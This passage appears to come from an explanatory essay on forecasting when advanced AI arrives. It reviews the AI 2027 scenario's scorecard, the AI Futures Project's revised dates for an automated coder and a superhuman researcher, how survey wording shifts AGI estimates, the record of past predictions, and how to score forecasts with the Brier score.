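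A check like that is useful only if it can fail. The forecasters chose so many of the model's settings by judgement that they could have made it agree with a wide range of views, and Lifland accepted this as a reason to distrust the forecast. But Kokotajlo moved to 2028 largely because of the model, and Lifland's own estimate also shifted. It is therefore fair to treat the 2025 date as the judgement of well-informed people who had done some calculations, which is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

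Someone who distrusts an assumption can often change it and run the model again. *The practical value of flawed models* gives an example from before titotal's critique appeared, in which its author set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero. That removed the strangest assumption but didn't reveal the other problems titotal found, because changing a setting doesn't test whether the code does what its developers say.

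### How the scenario has scored

In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that real progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

The scenario put its superhuman coder about 23 months after publication. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, the coder would take 35 months and arrive around March 2028. At 90% it would arrive around May 2027, and at 70% around December 2027. These dates assume that every kind of progress lags equally, which was not true in 2025. In the first grading, AI companies' revenue was at about 80% of its predicted level, while the amount by which AI sped up research, the measure that matters most for a takeoff, was at only 17%. That measure was the furthest behind, which the 65% average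 doesn't show.

In November, AI Futures Project graded the same measure very differently. It took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was now speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. If both gradings are right, AI's contribution to research went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it in less than a year. Some of the change may come from the measurements, since the November figure covers only one company and well-specified tasks. The project also had to convert between that figure and the scenario's multipliers, which apply only to algorithmic progress.

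Naam considers the scenario much too optimistic about the length of real research tasks that AI can finish, so a reader could find it ahead of or behind reality depending on the measure. The project's forecasters also grade their own forecasts, which is a weakness, although they published an unflattering 17%.

### How the authors' dates moved

Forecasters who follow the evidence should revise their dates, but readers need to know which milestone each date refers to. AI Futures Project uses three:

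- **Automated Coder.** The leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every task, and can automate all white-collar work.

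In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. The August forecasts also gave a range for each author:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
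| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three work together and see the same evidence, but their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. A headline that gave only Kokotajlo's median would leave out most of the disagreement.

#### A simple forecast to take apart

Lifland and colleagues also published a simple method that shows where such dates come from. It starts with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this doubles at a steady rate:

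months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting in August 2026, that gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives other dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
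|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04, which he considers about the lowest plausible value | April 2030 |
| Uplift now is 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |

All four dates are based on a reasonable reading of some evidence, and they span more than two and a half years. Much of that evidence comes from surveys in which employees estimate how much AI helps them. Exaggerating by a constant factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but growth will look faster than it is if employees exaggerate more as the models become more impressive.

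#### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts considerably. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said that all of them now expected one in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. They gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. They reached these judgements after trying several methods:

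| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of AI's research taste (its judgement about what to study and which experiments to run) | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Projection of how much of Anthropic's research its AI has automated | Late 2027 |
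| Projection of how much employees say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among the five methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they aren't independent. Most of them depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's own data, so a mistake in either source could move several of the dates together. The 15 milestone lists behind Kurzweil's second chart overlap in a similar way.

The first method also involves selection. Even in the project's most aggressive August forecast, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November was below 4%. The new method discards the runs that didn't match and forecasts from the rest. This is legitimate if the model is sound, but a result that unlikely suggests the model may be wrong, and the remaining runs may have matched for the wrong reason. When Lifland and colleagues also required runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted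 dates became later. They discuss why the model had failed but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

The 1.7 figure is uncertain. It comes from dividing Anthropic's doubled pace by the 1.2-fold pace that METR's estimates imply without AI. If the overall pace were 1.3, the low end of METR's plausible range, and AI's share were still 80%, AI's contribution would be about 1.2, which would hardly justify such a large revision.

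Other people who take the risk seriously were more cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027 instead of treating it as a possibility. He also thinks many of them should have revised their views months earlier, since METR largely confirmed what the companies had been saying. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opens with three of the most alarming recent quotations. It then explains that the most extreme view among them is an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, so the quotations alone would make the community seem more unanimous than it is.

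### How the wording moves the date

Two dates for "AGI" can differ by decades because the forecasters were answering different questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, reports an example from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of human occupations.

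An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. That makes the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations hard to justify. Sarma and colleagues explain it by saying that full automation also requires companies to put the machines to work, but respondents were told to consider whether automation was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. More likely, the word "occupation" made them think of surgeons and plumbers, while "task" made them think of something smaller and easier. RAND says language models wrote the first draft of Sarma and colleagues' review under human direction, which is another reason to check its explanations against the original survey.

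Answers also depend on whether people are asked for the year by which there is a 50% chance or for the chance by a certain year. According to RAND, differences in framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The same survey also shows a genuine change of opinion, because its wording was the same as the year before. The median for every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for occupations moved from 2164 to 2116.

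Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May 2026, with a stricter definition of AGI. The system had to do at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the human's cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other forecasts) in 2047.

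The 2050 figure applies only to the 80% of futures in which the panel agrees before 2100, but it is easy to misquote as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Experts were giving roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%. They put a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039, which works out to about a 20% chance by then. These conversions are rough because they combine medians from two separate answers.

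| What has to happen | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI good enough that a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI | Three AI Futures Project forecasters, August 2026 | November 2027 to January 2030 |
| Machines outperform humans at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Most of a panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | Experts, spring 2026 | 2050 |
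| Machines can do every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

Someone could use the first row to claim that experts expect AI to transform work within a few years, or the last row to claim that they expect it after everyone now working has retired. Mowshowitz lists other things people mean by "timelines", including the time until AI affects the physical world and the time until people can no longer change the course of events.

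### The record of past predictions

People have forecast human-level AI since the 1950s, and every predicted date that has passed was wrong. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. This suggests that many forecasters choose a date that is near enough to matter but too far off for them to be proved wrong soon.

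Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had used a column that recorded how a person reached a prediction, such as by appeal to expert authority, rather than whether the person was an expert. The finding still circulates, but it is not reliable evidence about expertise.

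The record of failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction that human-level AI would arrive by now has failed whether it arrives next year or never does. The failures are a good reason to distrust confidence, because confident people with plausible arguments have repeatedly been much too early. But they don't show that current forecasts are too early, since forecasters can now draw on measurements of working systems that nobody had in 1970. The 95 predictions were also not a random sample, because people with a striking date are more likely to publish it and other writers are more likely to remember it.

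Recent short-range forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that it would have been reasonable to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take between six and 18. He counted himself among those who underestimated progress.

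For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted that the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR estimated Mythos's 80% time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. These results cover a short period of unusually fast progress, so anyone who habitually predicts rapid change would have scored well. They are good evidence about forecasts for the next year or so, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of superintelligence.

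#### One forecaster's good record

Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten says it reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Some events happened earlier than it predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI mastered the strategy game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. A predicted rise in AI propaganda largely did not happen.

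That is an impressive record for a detailed forecast, and it deserves some weight. But people noticed this forecast because it turned out well. If 50 people had written detailed forecasts in 2021, each with a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. Kokotajlo's later forecasts are a better test of his skill, because readers were already watching when he made them.

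### Scoring a forecast from the whole list

A reader can apply the same procedure to a scenario, a company leader's promise or a sceptic's essay:

1. **List every dated claim that could turn out false.** *AI 2027* has the stock market rising 30% in 2026, which anyone can check once they have settled on an index. "AI takes some jobs" is much harder to score.
2. **Find the probability and the conditions.** A scenario usually gives no probability for each event, so look for the authors' separate forecasts. AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a long pause would leave them untested.
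3. **Write down each revision with its date and reason.** Check that the milestone hasn't changed along with the date. Revisions that always go the same way suggest that the forecaster is reacting too slowly to the evidence.
4. **Score everything on the list that has come due.** Decide what counts as a hit before looking up the results, and keep the claims that are still open in a separate column.

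When a forecaster has given probabilities, the Brier score combines the hits and misses into one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a claim that came true and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gave ten claims an 80% chance each, and seven came true. On the Brier score, where lower is better, each hit scores 0.04 and each miss 0.64. The average is 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Selective quoting would change the result to 0.04 if an admirer counted only the hits, or 0.64 if a critic counted only the misses.

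Sceptical forecasts need checking too. In mid-2025, *you can ignore that ai 2027 forecast* argued that nobody had to worry about AGI in 2027. Its main argument, a good one, was that research also requires people to judge results, choose goals and weigh approaches, and that the AI 2027 scenario hadn't shown how AI would learn to do this. METR still found AI weak at some of these tasks in November 2026.

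To argue that the laboratories were "quietly flailing", the essay listed selected disappointments, such as reasoning models failing at a puzzle, Microsoft cancelling data-centre leases and the payments company Klarna rehiring customer service staff. It named no successes from the same months. It also argued that OpenAI would already have released GPT-5 if it had a model that deserved the name. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and by September 2026 its successor had nearly completed FrontierMath Tier 4. The claim about AGI in 2027 is still unresolved, and the essay gave no probability by which to score it.
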